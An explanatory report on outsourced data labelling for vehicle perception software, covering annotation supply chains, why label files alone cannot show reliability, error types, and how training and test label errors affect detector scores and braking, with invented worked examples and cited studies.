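# Outsourced data labelling for vehicle software: what evidence of reliability a customer can demand

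## How is labelled driving data made, and by whom?

Data labelling, or data annotation, means adding information to a recording about what it shows, such as a box around a pedestrian and the word "pedestrian". The vehicle industry needs very large numbers of these labels to build perception systems, the software that detects and classifies what a vehicle's cameras, radar and other sensors record. People called annotators draw the labels or correct labels that a model has proposed. They often work for a specialised company, called an annotation provider, or for one of its subcontractors. The customer, the organisation that buys the labels, then has to decide whether it can rely on them.

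### Training data and test data

No programmer can write a rule that picks out a pedestrian from several million pixel values at dusk in the rain, so engineers have a model learn the rule from examples. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a break with older vehicle software, in which engineers wrote all of the logic in source code.

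In supervised learning, the usual method, the model takes a recorded image and outputs predicted boxes, each with a class such as "car". A program calculates how much the predictions differ from the labels (the loss) and slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce that difference. After many repetitions, the output resembles the labels. If annotators have consistently left out people sitting on benches, the model will tend to leave them out too.

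Engineers also score a finished model by comparing its output with labels, this time without adjusting the model. They run it on recordings not used in training and count how many of the labelled pedestrians it finds. The labels serve as ground truth, meaning that everyone treats them as correct, so errors in them distort the score. If both the annotator and the model miss a pedestrian, the miss does not appear in the statistics.

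*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, describes the usual division of a dataset into three parts. Training data are the largest part, development data help engineers choose settings and compare versions, and test data stay untouched until the end. The parts must not overlap, which is hard to ensure because consecutive video frames are almost identical, and two drives down the same street show the same buildings and often the same parked cars. If the test data include near-copies of training images, the model's score will overstate how well it performs on new ones.

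### Kinds of label

Labels differ in how much they record and how long they take to make. The table compares the main kinds using one example, a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. The table also mentions lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of points in space.

| Kind of label | What the annotator records | For this pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Class | One category from a fixed list | "Pedestrian", rather than "cyclist" |
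| 2D box | A rectangle in the image (four numbers) | Head to feet, or only the visible half, depending on the instructions |
| 3D box | A block in space: position, length, width, height and heading | The spot on the road where the person stands, in metres, often drawn in the lidar points |
| Pixel mask | The class of every single pixel | The silhouette, without the pixels of the van |
| Track | One identity number kept over successive frames | "Pedestrian 17" in every frame, from which a walking speed follows |
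| Attribute | A further property from a list | "Occluded", that is, partly hidden |

Customers combine these kinds as the function requires. Abbaspour and colleagues also mention attributes such as whether an object is relevant to the driving task and which lane it belongs to.

### One batch, from the road to the correction

The worked examples from here on use a purchase whose companies and figures are invented. A company that makes automatic emergency brakes for a vehicle maker buys labels for 100,000 camera frames (single images). The delivery will contain 3 million 2D boxes, 200,000 of them around pedestrians. The annotation provider does part of the work and subcontracts the rest. On average, a frame has thirty boxes, two of them around pedestrians, so pedestrians account for one box in fifteen, though they are a main reason for having the brake. A batch of 1,000 frames has about 30,000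 boxes, including about 2,000 around pedestrians.

Cars fitted with sensors record the data. If a car has several sensors, engineers must align them in time and space, or the same person will appear in two places. Fleets record far more than anyone can label, so somebody has to choose what to label. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty practitioners and researchers from six companies and four research organisations in Europe, and report that some teams could annotate only a fifth of what they had collected. Teams may select data to meet a list of requirements, such as a set number of frames at night or from each country. They may also select it based on their current model; one developer told Heyn and colleagues that the team looks for the kind of data on which its model is uncertain.

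Before labelling starts, the customer and the provider need annotation instructions, a document that tells annotators what to label and how. It covers, for example, whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, and whether the box drawn around a person should include legs hidden behind a van. The instructions are part of a larger annotation specification, which contains all the agreed requirements for the labels and the process of making them. Customers often write the first version of the instructions, but annotators may not be given that version. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) is a companion paper on the same interviews, and one of its co-authors is from the Swedish annotation provider Kognic. It quotes an expert at an annotation company whose staff frequently revise the instructions that clients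 send. The expert thinks annotators should not have to read 140 pages.

Next, in many projects, a model draws the first boxes, called pre-labels, to save annotators time. If an annotator needs ten seconds to draw and classify a box from nothing, the batch takes 83 hours and the whole purchase more than 8,300, or about five years of one person's working time. Kognic's *Zenseact Case Study* describes how pre-labels are used in production at Zenseact, which writes driver-assistance software for Volvo Cars. Zenseact imports model-generated labels into Kognic's tool, where annotators confirm or adjust them. The price of a label depends on whether the annotator creates, adjusts or only verifies it. Kognic puts the savings at up to about 47 per cent for moving objects and 38 per cent for static ones. Because the case study is a vendor's advertisement, it is better evidence that the arrangement exists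 than of how much it saves.

The annotator opens the frame, adds boxes for objects the model missed, deletes boxes that contain no object and corrects misplaced edges. Annotators often have a time limit, and Heyn and colleagues give twenty seconds per image as an example. In the invented purchase, that would leave two thirds of a second for each of the thirty boxes, which is enough to glance at pre-labels but not to draw the boxes from scratch. There may also be many annotators. One developer whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed in 2021 or 2022 had seen the same type of object given different classes in different images, because hundreds of people had read the specification differently. The developer considered this a bigger problem than boxes that were two pixels off.

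A reviewer, usually a more experienced annotator or a supervisor, may then go over the work and change labels. A quality expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that supervisors sometimes alter a label only because they interpret the case differently. The quality check itself assesses the batch as a whole, and part of it can be automatic. At Zenseact, rules written for each task flag the mistakes that would cost most to repair later. People also check a sample manually, the size of which depends on budget and deadlines. Saeeda and colleagues report a case in which the share of work checked manually fell from 10 to 5 per cent. For the batch of 1,000 frames, that would mean checking 50 frames instead of 100, and roughly 100 of the 2,000 pedestrians.

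The provider delivers files that list the boxes in each frame, with their coordinates, classes and attributes. Labelling seldom ends with delivery. The customer may return a batch because it finds faults or because its requirements have changed. An expert at an annotation company described finished batches being sent back for correction after a new property was added to the requirements. Labels can also come back much later. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" loop in which engineers collect wrong predictions and suspected labelling errors from a system in use, send those recordings for relabelling, and retrain the model on the result. After a few rounds, the dataset contains labels from different dates and, quite possibly, from different versions of the instructions.

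### The companies in the chain

The vehicle industry names companies by their distance from the finished car. The OEM (original equipment manufacturer) makes the vehicle. A Tier-1 supplies the OEM directly, for instance with a braking system or a perception sensor, and a Tier-2 supplies the Tier-1. In the invented purchase, the emergency-brake company is a Tier-1 and its annotation provider is a Tier-2. Saeeda and colleagues also classify the annotation company among their interviewees as a Tier-2.

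The label describes a provider's position in a contract, though, and one provider can hold different positions in different contracts. Kognic names both BMW, an OEM, and Bosch, a supplier, among its customers. A provider may also share a job with another firm. In August 2026 Kognic (2026) announced a partnership with Mobilix, a South Korean autonomous-driving company. According to AutoTechInsight's *Kognic partners with Mobilix to provide human feedback tooling in South Korea* (2026), Kognic contributes the annotation platform and Mobilix the "field execution services". A Korean customer of this offer therefore depends on both companies for its data.

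Customers label data in-house, hire an external provider, or combine the two. In-house labelling puts annotators close to the engineers who will use the result, but a machine-learning expert at an OEM told Saeeda and colleagues that internal teams may explain the rules in meetings and never write them down properly, so that people soon forget them. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025), a study of data work on three continents, treats outsourcing as the normal case for producers of self-driving cars, which concentrate on design and engineering and leave the lower-paid work to outside firms. In the mixed arrangement at Zenseact, models produce the first labels, annotators work on them in the provider's tool, and the customer's engineers still review some of the output, though less than they used to.

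External providers include quite different kinds of employer. Sama, an annotation company whose clients include autonomous-vehicle developers, runs its own delivery centres. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores companies on working conditions, found that Sama had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya, about 300 in Uganda, and a further one per cent of its workforce engaged through another company in India. Fairwork assessed only the African sites. As of October 2025, Sama gave its workers no permanent contracts, and their fixed terms followed the length of client projects. Fairwork had no access to the sites and did not claim that the 32 workers it interviewed were a representative sample, but the contract terms come from Sama's own evidence. These terms matter to a customer because the people who knew a batch's instructions may have left if it comes back for correction after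 the project has closed.

Crowd platforms split a job into small tasks and offer them online to people who count as independent contractors rather than employees. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), which covers AI in general and not driving data specifically, describes this as the way most data workers find tasks, on platforms such as Appen and Clickworker. A Venezuelan worker in Medellín, whom the news agency AFP interviewed for Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), was active on five platforms at once and earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task.

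It is hard to say how much driving data goes through such platforms. Tubaro and colleagues note that companies with confidential data tend to avoid open marketplaces. Recordings from an unreleased sensor set would count as confidential. They add that Appen and Clickworker increasingly sell a managed service, with trained and supervised teams, so a customer can no longer tell from a platform's name which kind of work it is buying.

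Work can also pass to more companies and people than the contract suggests, without any decision by the customer. In fieldwork between 2018 and 2022, Tubaro and colleagues met a French worker who checked a voice assistant for an American company. A Chinese platform had taken the job, advertised it on a Japanese website, and used one subcontractor in Spain for recruitment and another in Italy for daily management. In Madagascar they found workers with good ratings who secured tasks on international platforms and shared them with relatives and friends, sometimes in their living rooms. Neither case involved driving data, and a vehicle supplier's contract may well forbid both arrangements.

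Requirements have to pass down the same chain. A researcher whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed said that the requirements OEMs define may never reach the suppliers directly, and that annotators end up with incomplete or altered instructions. In the invented purchase, the vehicle maker has a contract with the Tier-1, the Tier-1 with the provider, and the provider with the subcontractor, whose annotators have a fourth contract with their employer. The Tier-1 has signed only the first two, so it has no contract with the subcontractor or its annotators.

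## Why can a customer not judge the labels from the delivered files alone?

The emergency-brake company in the invented purchase can open any of the 100,000 frames it receives and look at the boxes, but the files do not contain the information it needs to decide how far to rely on them. This problem came up when Heyn and colleagues interviewed people in the Swedish vehicle industry.

### The interview study

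The researchers wanted to know why vehicle makers and their suppliers find it hard to specify the data and labels they need, and how this affects sourcing and contracts. Between December 2021 and April 2022 they held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies: three vehicle makers, one supplier and one annotation company. They interviewed people in groups because they did not expect any one person to know about perception, machine learning, requirements and safety. In April 2022 they presented preliminary findings at a workshop with 25 people from industry, five of whom had also been interviewed.

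They concluded that a company receiving labelled data from a subcontractor cannot judge how reliable the data are without an annotation specification that includes information about the labelling process. One interviewee, who worked on automated driving and driver assistance, said that a supplier has to explain its process and how it guarantees quality, whether it labels in-house or outsources the work, and the customer then has to judge. The interviewee added that even a customer that sets a quality requirement has no clear way to measure whether the labels meet it.

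This is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. The researchers quote only one person in direct support of it, and they did not compare buyers with and without a specification. One of the seven researchers worked at the annotation company Kognic and another at Zenseact, a Kognic customer. Later interviews point to the same conclusion. In 2024 and 2025, interviewees told Saeeda and colleagues that datasets sometimes lack information about how they were labelled, and that no common benchmark exists for comparing providers. However, they also found that companies now typically keep their instructions under version control, although one interviewee still could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem.

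### Why inconsistent classes worried practitioners more than pixels

At the workshop, participants voted on the problems that mattered most to them. They could choose several topics but give each only one vote, and they cast 31 votes on annotation. Consistency received five votes (16 per cent), correctness four (13 per cent) and pixel precision none. The gap between consistency and pixel precision is more informative than the one-vote gap between consistency and correctness, though a separate entry called "annotation precision" received one vote.

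One interviewee said from experience that "it's much easier to solve the preciseness problem than the consistency problem." If the box around a pedestrian 40 pixels wide sits two pixels too far to the right, the area it shares with the correct box is still 90 per cent of the total area the two cover. Other annotators will place boxes too far to the left, and over many examples the offsets partly cancel out. But if half the annotators class a person on a kick scooter as a pedestrian and the other half choose "cyclist", the model gets contradictory labels for the same kind of image, and adding more frames labelled the same way doesn't resolve the contradiction. Somebody has to settle the rule and then find all the labels that break it.

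The same offset matters more on small objects. For a distant pedestrian eight pixels wide, it reduces the overlap to 60 per cent. There is also some experimental evidence against the practitioners' ranking. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports that errors in classes and errors in boxes did comparable damage to a detector. In the test, the researchers gave a wrong class to a random fifth of the objects in KITTI, a public dataset of driving recordings. The practitioners were worried about less random errors, where the class depended on how each annotator had read the specification.

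### What the files leave out

The label files do not contain the rules that the annotators followed. KITTI, for instance, has classes for cars, vans, trucks and trams but none for buses, and some buses are labelled "truck". The files do not show whether KITTI's makers decided this or individual annotators picked the nearest class. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, treat labelling a bus as a truck as a clear error. They commissioned new labels for KITTI and three other public datasets, but found no explicit labelling rules for KITTI and had to write their own after inspecting the existing labels. A customer without the instructions would also have to infer the rules from the labels.

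The delivered files also don't show where annotators were unsure. An annotator who cannot tell whether a dark shape is a person or a bin must either draw a box or leave it out, and in the file that guess looks as certain as an obvious case. One person interviewed by Heyn and colleagues asked whether annotators should mark such objects as unclear, since a wrong label may be worse than one marked unclear. The instructions did not properly define what to do in such cases.

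The customer also cannot see how a label was made. A box that a model proposed and an annotator accepted at a glance looks the same as one that an annotator drew and a reviewer checked. One person told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators had trusted automated tools too much and rubber-stamped the tools' labels. Another recalled systematically wrong labels in some subsets, such as red cars, and thought that supervisors might have interpreted the case differently.

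When an annotator leaves out an object, the file has no entry for it, so the customer cannot tell from the file where a box is missing. These omissions are not necessarily random. According to Saeeda and colleagues, annotators often skip rare and difficult cases to meet their quotas.

As a result, two deliveries with the same error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose the invented purchase could turn out in two ways, each with 2,000 pedestrians left unlabelled, or about one for every hundred pedestrian boxes delivered, and that the recordings show 2,500 people in wheelchairs. In the first delivery, tired annotators overlooked pedestrians of every kind, so about 25 of the wheelchair users have no box. In the second, one of the subcontractor's teams took "pedestrian" to mean someone on foot, and all 2,000 unlabelled people are wheelchair users. Training on the second delivery treats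 four out of five wheelchair users as background and penalises the model for drawing boxes around them, so the brake may fail to react to people in wheelchairs.

Information about the labelling process helps the customer tell these deliveries apart. The definition of "pedestrian" in the instructions, the annotators' questions about it and a record of which team labelled which batch could each lead the customer to the wheelchair problem, and the record would also show which batches to send back. In the first delivery, evidence of rushed work or reduced checks would suggest that errors are spread across all the batches and will take more effort to correct. Process information can show the customer where errors of the same kind are likely to be concentrated, but it cannot replace an inspection of the labels, because a supplier may have good instructions and ignore them.

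Some practitioners go further. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners between April and June 2026, nine of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. One of the nine said that "any data without lineage is not trustable", where lineage means the record of the data's origin and history. That claim is too strong if the customer can test the labels in other ways, and there are two obvious ways to try.

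### Relabelling a sample

The customer could ask its own staff to relabel 1,000 random frames and compare the results with the delivered labels. With about 2,000 pedestrians in the sample, this would give a fair estimate of the overall error rate. It would probably expose the wheelchair problem too, because the sample would contain about 25 wheelchair users, 20 of them without a box.

The sample can easily miss rarer cases. If the recordings show 50 people lying on the road, each in a different frame, the sample will more likely than not contain none of them. A customer who reads the labelling instructions may learn within minutes whether annotators were supposed to label such people.

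The people who relabel the sample also need rules, and the number of errors they find depends heavily on those rules. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of pedestrians in the KITTI dataset, asked annotators to mark every visible person. For each box, eleven annotators then answered whether it contained a real human, and eleven answered what the person was doing, with extra answers in disputed cases. The original dataset had 896 pedestrian labels in the 1,497 images compared. Judged by the new labels, it had missed between 42 and 683 pedestrians, depending on the rules.

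The higher figure counts people of any size, anywhere in the image, whose probability of being pedestrians, based on the answers, was at least 50 per cent. The lower figure counts only people at least 40 pixels high, with a probability of at least 80 per cent, and excludes the "don't care" regions, where KITTI's makers had left objects unlabelled. Both figures come from the same images, so the sixteenfold difference is due entirely to the counting rules. A customer that does not know its supplier's minimum size for a pedestrian may count correct omissions as errors, or excuse real errors.

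Careful relabelling is also slow. In that study, drawing and validating took almost four minutes of annotators' time per box, which would come to about 127 hours for the 2,000 pedestrians in the sample. When the researchers simplified the check by replacing the two questions with the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?", the answers introduced several hundred new errors, even with eleven annotators per box. Software can flag suspicious labels by comparing them with a model's predictions, but the methods that Penquitt and colleagues tested missed up to 66 per cent of the errors.

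### Scoring the trained model

Even if a customer cares more about the model than the labels, a high score for finding pedestrians does not show that the labels are good enough, because the score depends on the labels in the test data. If the Tier-1 sets aside 10,000 frames of its delivery for testing, the same teams will have labelled those frames and the training frames under the same instructions. In the delivery with the wheelchair problem, the model has learned to ignore most wheelchair users, but its score stays high because the test labels also leave most of them out. A better model that found them would get a lower score, because the scoring program would count each unlabelled wheelchair user the model found as a false alarm.

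KITTI shows how much a score can depend on shared labelling habits. In their 2026 paper, Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against both the original and the new labels. Three were trained on KITTI's original labels, and the other three, which find objects from a text description, were not trained on KITTI. The table gives each detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when the detector finds more of the labelled objects, places its boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

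| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels | Score against original labels | Score against new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | No | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The scores of the detectors trained on the original labels fell by more than half, while the other detectors' scores rose slightly. Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first, so a customer comparing these models would have chosen a different one with each set of labels.

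Part of the drop reflects a change of rules rather than mistakes in the old labels. The new labels cover the "don't care" regions and many small objects that KITTI's makers left out on purpose. But small objects cannot explain all of the drop, because RT-DETR's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, the three trained detectors scored four to six points higher against the new labels. Cityscapes has official guidelines, which the researchers followed closely, but these may not fully explain the difference, since the original Cityscapes labels were also more complete than KITTI's.

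Some teams check labels with a trained model, but this method has a similar weakness. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that the team trains a first model, runs it over all the data and treats an unusually large difference between prediction and label as a sign that the label is wrong. This can find isolated mistakes in far more data than people could review. But if the model has learned not to detect wheelchair users, its predictions match labels that omit them, so the check does not flag the omission.

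The Tier-1 could pay a second provider to label the test frames independently. That would help catch errors caused by one team's misreading or carelessness. But if the written definition of a pedestrian is at fault, a second provider given the same instructions may leave out the same people.

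## Which labelling errors matter, and what do they do to a perception system?

A delivery of 3 million boxes will contain errors, and correcting all of them would cost too much. The customer therefore needs to know which kinds of error do the most damage to its perception system.

### Eighteen types of error

Saeeda and colleagues, one of whom works at Kognic, built a taxonomy of 18 error types from 19 interviews with 20 people. The interviews took place between October 2024 and April 2025, and each lasted at least two hours. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the team then dropped every error that came up three times or fewer. Four experts, one at an OEM, one at a Tier-1 and two at Tier-2s, checked the taxonomy. The OEM's expert likened it to a "failure-mode catalogue", a list of the ways a component can fail.

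Because of the cut-off, the taxonomy covers the errors that people in the industry mention often. It doesn't measure how common each error is in real data or how much harm it does, and one of the Tier-2 experts asked for a matrix of severity and probability to fill that gap. The researchers sort the errors into problems of completeness, accuracy and consistency, and the table also separates faults in the data from faults in the process.

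| Group | Faults in the labels or recordings | Faults in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; omitted edge cases; selection bias; sensors out of step or badly calibrated | No feedback loop; gaps in privacy and compliance |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; faulty box; wrong level of detail; errors driven by bias | Insufficient guidance |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; labels that do not line up across sensors | Ambiguous instructions; annotators who do not know the purpose; poor hand-offs; little review and logging; no common standards |

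Eight of the 18 entries are thus not label errors. A missing feedback loop, for instance, means that annotators never hear about their recurring mistakes and go on making them. The taxonomy lists it under completeness because it is one way data stay incomplete, but nobody can count missing feedback loops in a delivered file. The taxonomy also has separate entries for causes and their effects, so one unclear rule about scooters could show up as ambiguous instructions, disagreement between annotators and wrong classes. A buyer can use the list to prepare questions for a supplier, but should not add up its entries to get an error rate.

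The simplest error is an object without a box. An annotator might, for example, overlook a child standing between two parked cars. The researchers don't list this error separately, but they give missing objects as an example of incomplete data. It is probably the error to look for first, since it was the most common in all four public datasets that Penquitt and colleagues relabelled.

In a wrong-class error, the annotator boxes an object but gives it the wrong class. If annotators mark a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, the software may predict that the person will move at cycling speed. Sometimes the list of classes doesn't include the right one. One interviewee had worked with a list from the United States that did not include trams.

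A box that is too small can make an object seem further away than it is. A validation expert at an OEM warned Saeeda and colleagues that underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. Suppose a system estimates distance from the point where the box meets a flat road, using a camera 1.4 metres above the ground with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian 20 metres away appear 1,000 × 1.4 / 20 = 70 pixels below the horizon. If annotators routinely cut off the shoes and the model learns to end its boxes seven pixels too high, the system will estimate the distance as 22.2 metres.

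Edge cases are rare situations that the instructions do not foresee, such as a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole. The same validation expert pointed out that nobody can write explicit rules for scenarios that are not yet known. Annotators need a way to flag these cases.

Sensor misalignment can put a carefully drawn box in the wrong place. A rotating lidar typically takes about 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, so it records different objects at different moments, yet datasets usually give all the boxes from one scan the same time stamp. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres during the scan. If an annotator fits its box to points recorded 30 milliseconds after the time stamp, the box will be 90 centimetres ahead of where the car was at the stamped time.

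In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in ten sequences from each of three datasets, one of them private. Several of the researchers work for the truck maker Traton. Their program moved each box until it fitted both the lidar points and a physically possible path. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from their corrected positions. Most of the displacement lay along the direction of travel and it tended to grow with speed, as one would expect if timing were the cause. Boxes were as far off on nearby objects as on distant ones. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 15 centimetres during a whole scan, so this error matters more for vehicles.

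### Random errors in training labels

Researchers measure the effect of a labelling error by corrupting a known share of the training labels, training a detector on them and scoring it against labels they left unchanged. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, co-written by engineers from the supplier Continental, reports this test on small samples of KITTI and of BDD100K, another public driving dataset. The table shows the detector's average precision, averaged over all classes.

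| Change to the training labels | KITTI (598 images) | BDD100K (698 images) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 14.4 |
| 20% of boxes removed | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| 50% of boxes removed | 29.4 | 9.5 |
| Boxes moved and resized by about a tenth, in 20% of images | 39.4 | 11.8 |
| The same, by about a fifth | 35.0 | 11.3 |
| One false box added to each image | 41.6 | 14.2 |
| Five false boxes added to each image | 33.3 | 13.0 |
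| Wrong class given to 20% of objects | 35.9 | – |

On KITTI, giving a fifth of the objects the wrong class lowered the score by 11 points, about twice as much as removing a fifth of the boxes. A wrong class may do more harm than a missing box because it also gives the model a false example of a second class. The effect per wrong label may be larger than these figures suggest, since the researchers put the accuracy of the altered class labels at 87 per cent rather than 80.

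More data only partly offset the effect of missing boxes. When the team used a BDD100K sample ten times as large, removing 20 per cent of the boxes lowered the score by 11 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the small sample. Removing 50 per cent lowered it by 26 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the small sample.

Other experiments make detectors look more robust. *Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) used COCO, a much larger dataset of everyday photographs, and a detector that scored 37.4 with clean labels. With errors in 20 per cent of the labels, wrong classes lowered the score by 2.4 points, badly placed boxes by 2.0, missing boxes by 1.3 and false boxes by 0.9. Removing a fifth of the boxes therefore lowered the score by about 3 per cent on COCO and 11 per cent on KITTI. The two teams used different detectors as well as different data, so the cause of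 the gap isn't clear. Earlier researchers also disagreed about missing boxes, with some reporting a steep decline and others little effect.

The detector tolerated errors less well when Ryoo and colleagues combined all four types. At 5 per cent of each, it lost 1.7 points, about the sum of the separate losses. At 20 per cent of each, it lost 10.8 points, compared with 6.6 for the separate losses combined, and at 40 per cent its score fell to 1.0. The size of the drop also depended on the detector. Another one, FCOS, started with a slightly lower score but still scored 9.0 at 40 per cent.

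The effect of labelling errors also depends on object size. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024), a study of images in which objects are often only a few pixels across, detectors lost less than two points with up to 60 per cent of missing or extra labels, but nearly half their score with 30 per cent box noise. Distant pedestrians are also small, but the figures from aerial images can't be assumed to apply to a car's camera.

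A program generated all of these errors. Researchers have also corrected errors that annotators made in KAIST, a pedestrian dataset with colour and thermal images, including missing boxes and wrong labels. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) reports that training on the corrected labels reduced the detector's miss rate from 11.63 to 7.45 per cent. The labelling errors had therefore caused about a third of the misses, and other researchers were using the dataset uncorrected.

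### Errors that recur in the same kind of case

A simplified calculation shows why a model can cope with random omissions. Take a group of very similar images that all show a pedestrian, and suppose annotators have labelled the pedestrian in a share *q* of them. The model cannot tell the images apart, so it gives all of them the same confidence *p* that a pedestrian is present. With cross-entropy, a common loss function for classification, its average loss is

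−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If annotators overlook 1 per cent of pedestrians at random, the model learns a confidence of 0.99. If they overlook 20 per cent, it learns 0.8, which is still far more than it gives to an empty pavement.

Average precision may hardly change in the second case, because it depends on how predictions rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. But an emergency brake needs a confidence threshold. If engineers have set it at 0.85, a detection with a confidence of 0.8 will not trigger the brake. Ryoo and colleagues observed that confidence tended to fall when they added label errors, and they warned that average precision may not fully reflect this. A customer that retrains a model on new labels should therefore check the threshold again, even if average precision has stayed the same.

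The calculation also explains why the two deliveries in the invented purchase differ so much despite their equal error rates. Random omissions leave *q* at about 0.99 for every kind of pedestrian. If one team has left out 2,000 of the 2,500 wheelchair users, *q* is 0.2 for them, and labelling more data in the same way would not raise it. A real model would probably do somewhat better, because a person in a wheelchair shares features with other pedestrians.

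*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) describes an experiment close to this situation. Researchers had existing models label BDD images, trained new detectors on those labels and compared them with a detector trained on human labels. For the class "person", the best new detector scored 43, against 51 with human labels. For riders and motorcycles, most of the new detectors scored zero and none scored more than about 4, against 31 and 32 with human labels. Someone who looked only at the "person" score would have thought the automatic labels fairly good. The researchers suggested that more descriptive class names in the text prompt could fix the missing labels.

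A smaller study, *3D Annotation Of Arbitrary Objects In The Wild* (2021), found the same pattern in the parts of an object. A model trained on imperfect labels did almost as well as the labels themselves in most of eight categories, and the researchers concluded that good models do not need perfect labels. The exception was scooters, where the labels consistently left out small details. The model's outlines of scooters overlapped the true shape by only 63 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the labels. The test had only 100 images.

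Box errors can also be systematic, in which case they don't cancel out. Annotators of the Caltech pedestrian dataset drew boxes in some video frames, and software filled in the frames between by moving each box in a straight line. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) explains that people bob up and down as they walk, so this method left the boxes in most frames slightly out of place. The problem became visible when the researchers required predicted and labelled boxes to overlap by 80 per cent, and they drew new boxes for the dataset.

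This evidence supports the engineers' worry about systematic errors, but it doesn't show how much worse they are than random ones. A direct test would corrupt the same number of labels in two ways, once at random and once in a single kind of case. The KITTI and COCO experiments tested only random errors. Ryoo and colleagues chose random class changes because realistic confusions would have required a separate set-up for each dataset.

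### Errors in test labels

A labelling error in the training data changes the model, but other examples may outweigh it, and if they do not, a good test can still reveal the damage. An error in the test data misleads engineers about the model's performance without changing the model itself, and there may be no later check to correct the mistake.

Suppose the Tier-1 tests its model on 10,000 frames with 20,000 labelled pedestrians. The model finds 19,000 of them, so the measured detection rate is 95 per cent, exactly what the vehicle maker requires. The frames also show 1,000 pedestrians whom the annotators did not label, and the true detection rate depends on which pedestrians these are.

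| | Unlabelled pedestrians are mostly half hidden or in the dark | Unlabelled pedestrians are like the others |
|---|---|---|
| Measured detection rate | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Unlabelled pedestrians the model finds | 400 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| True detection rate | 19,400 of 21,000, or 92.4% | 19,950 of 21,000, or 95.0% |
| Pedestrians the model really misses | 1,600 | 1,050 |
| Correct detections counted as false alarms | 400 | 950 |

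If annotators have left out the difficult cases, the model misses 1,600 people but the test report lists 1,000, so the model passes the test despite failing the requirement. If the omissions are random, the measured detection rate is right, but the test counts 950 correct detections as false alarms. Engineers might respond by raising the confidence threshold, which would make the model miss more real pedestrians.

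Errors in test labels can also make a model look worse than it is. If a labeller marks a litter bin as a pedestrian, a model that correctly detects no pedestrian there is scored as having missed one.

Justo Miro and colleagues measured how much label errors alone can change a detector's score. They displaced the boxes in the validation data of Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, by random amounts similar to the errors they had found. The average precision of VoxelNeXt, a published 3D detector, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. That 4.5-point drop is about twice the 2.3 points by which VoxelNeXt had led an earlier detector on the original labels.

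Comparisons between models can be less sensitive to labelling errors than the scores themselves. When Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on COCO with their more complete labels, the scores fell by up to five points, but the same detector came first and only detectors next to each other in the ranking swapped places. On KITTI the order did change. Imperfect test labels may therefore be good enough more often for a customer choosing between two models than for one that has to show a 95 per cent detection rate, because that requirement applies to the score itself.

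For the invented purchase, this is a reason to spend more per frame on the test data. The test frames make up a tenth of the delivery, and an error in their labels affects the decision whether to release the braking system.

### From a lower score to a late brake

The experiments show that label errors change detection scores, but none of them involved a braking vehicle. Justo Miro and colleagues suggest that errors in training data could "arguably" cause similar losses in real traffic. They left testing this for future work because it would require correcting whole datasets and retraining the models.

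Beyond the score, the evidence is mostly professional judgement. The validation expert warns about undersized boxes from experience. The four experts who checked the taxonomy also draw on experience when they say that systematic mislabelling and missing edge cases are among the most damaging errors. Saeeda and colleagues write that errors can propagate to unsafe behaviour, but they list studies relating particular errors to model performance as future work. Abbaspour and colleagues warn of "catastrophic failures" from deficient datasets without measuring how often label errors cause them. These people know the systems well and describe a plausible mechanism, but a customer cannot work out from their statements how many wrong labels it takes to make a vehicle brake late.

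A score for single frames does not translate directly into braking performance, because the braking system relies on many frames of the same pedestrian. If a model missed a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames, and each miss were independent, it would miss the person five times in a row in only one case in 100,000. The real figure would be higher, because consecutive frames are similar and the misses are therefore not independent. If the model has learned from its labels to treat wheelchair users as background, it may miss the same person in every frame, and the vehicle would then depend on another sensor, such as radar, to detect an obstacle.

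## What should the annotation instructions contain, and what shows that they were followed?

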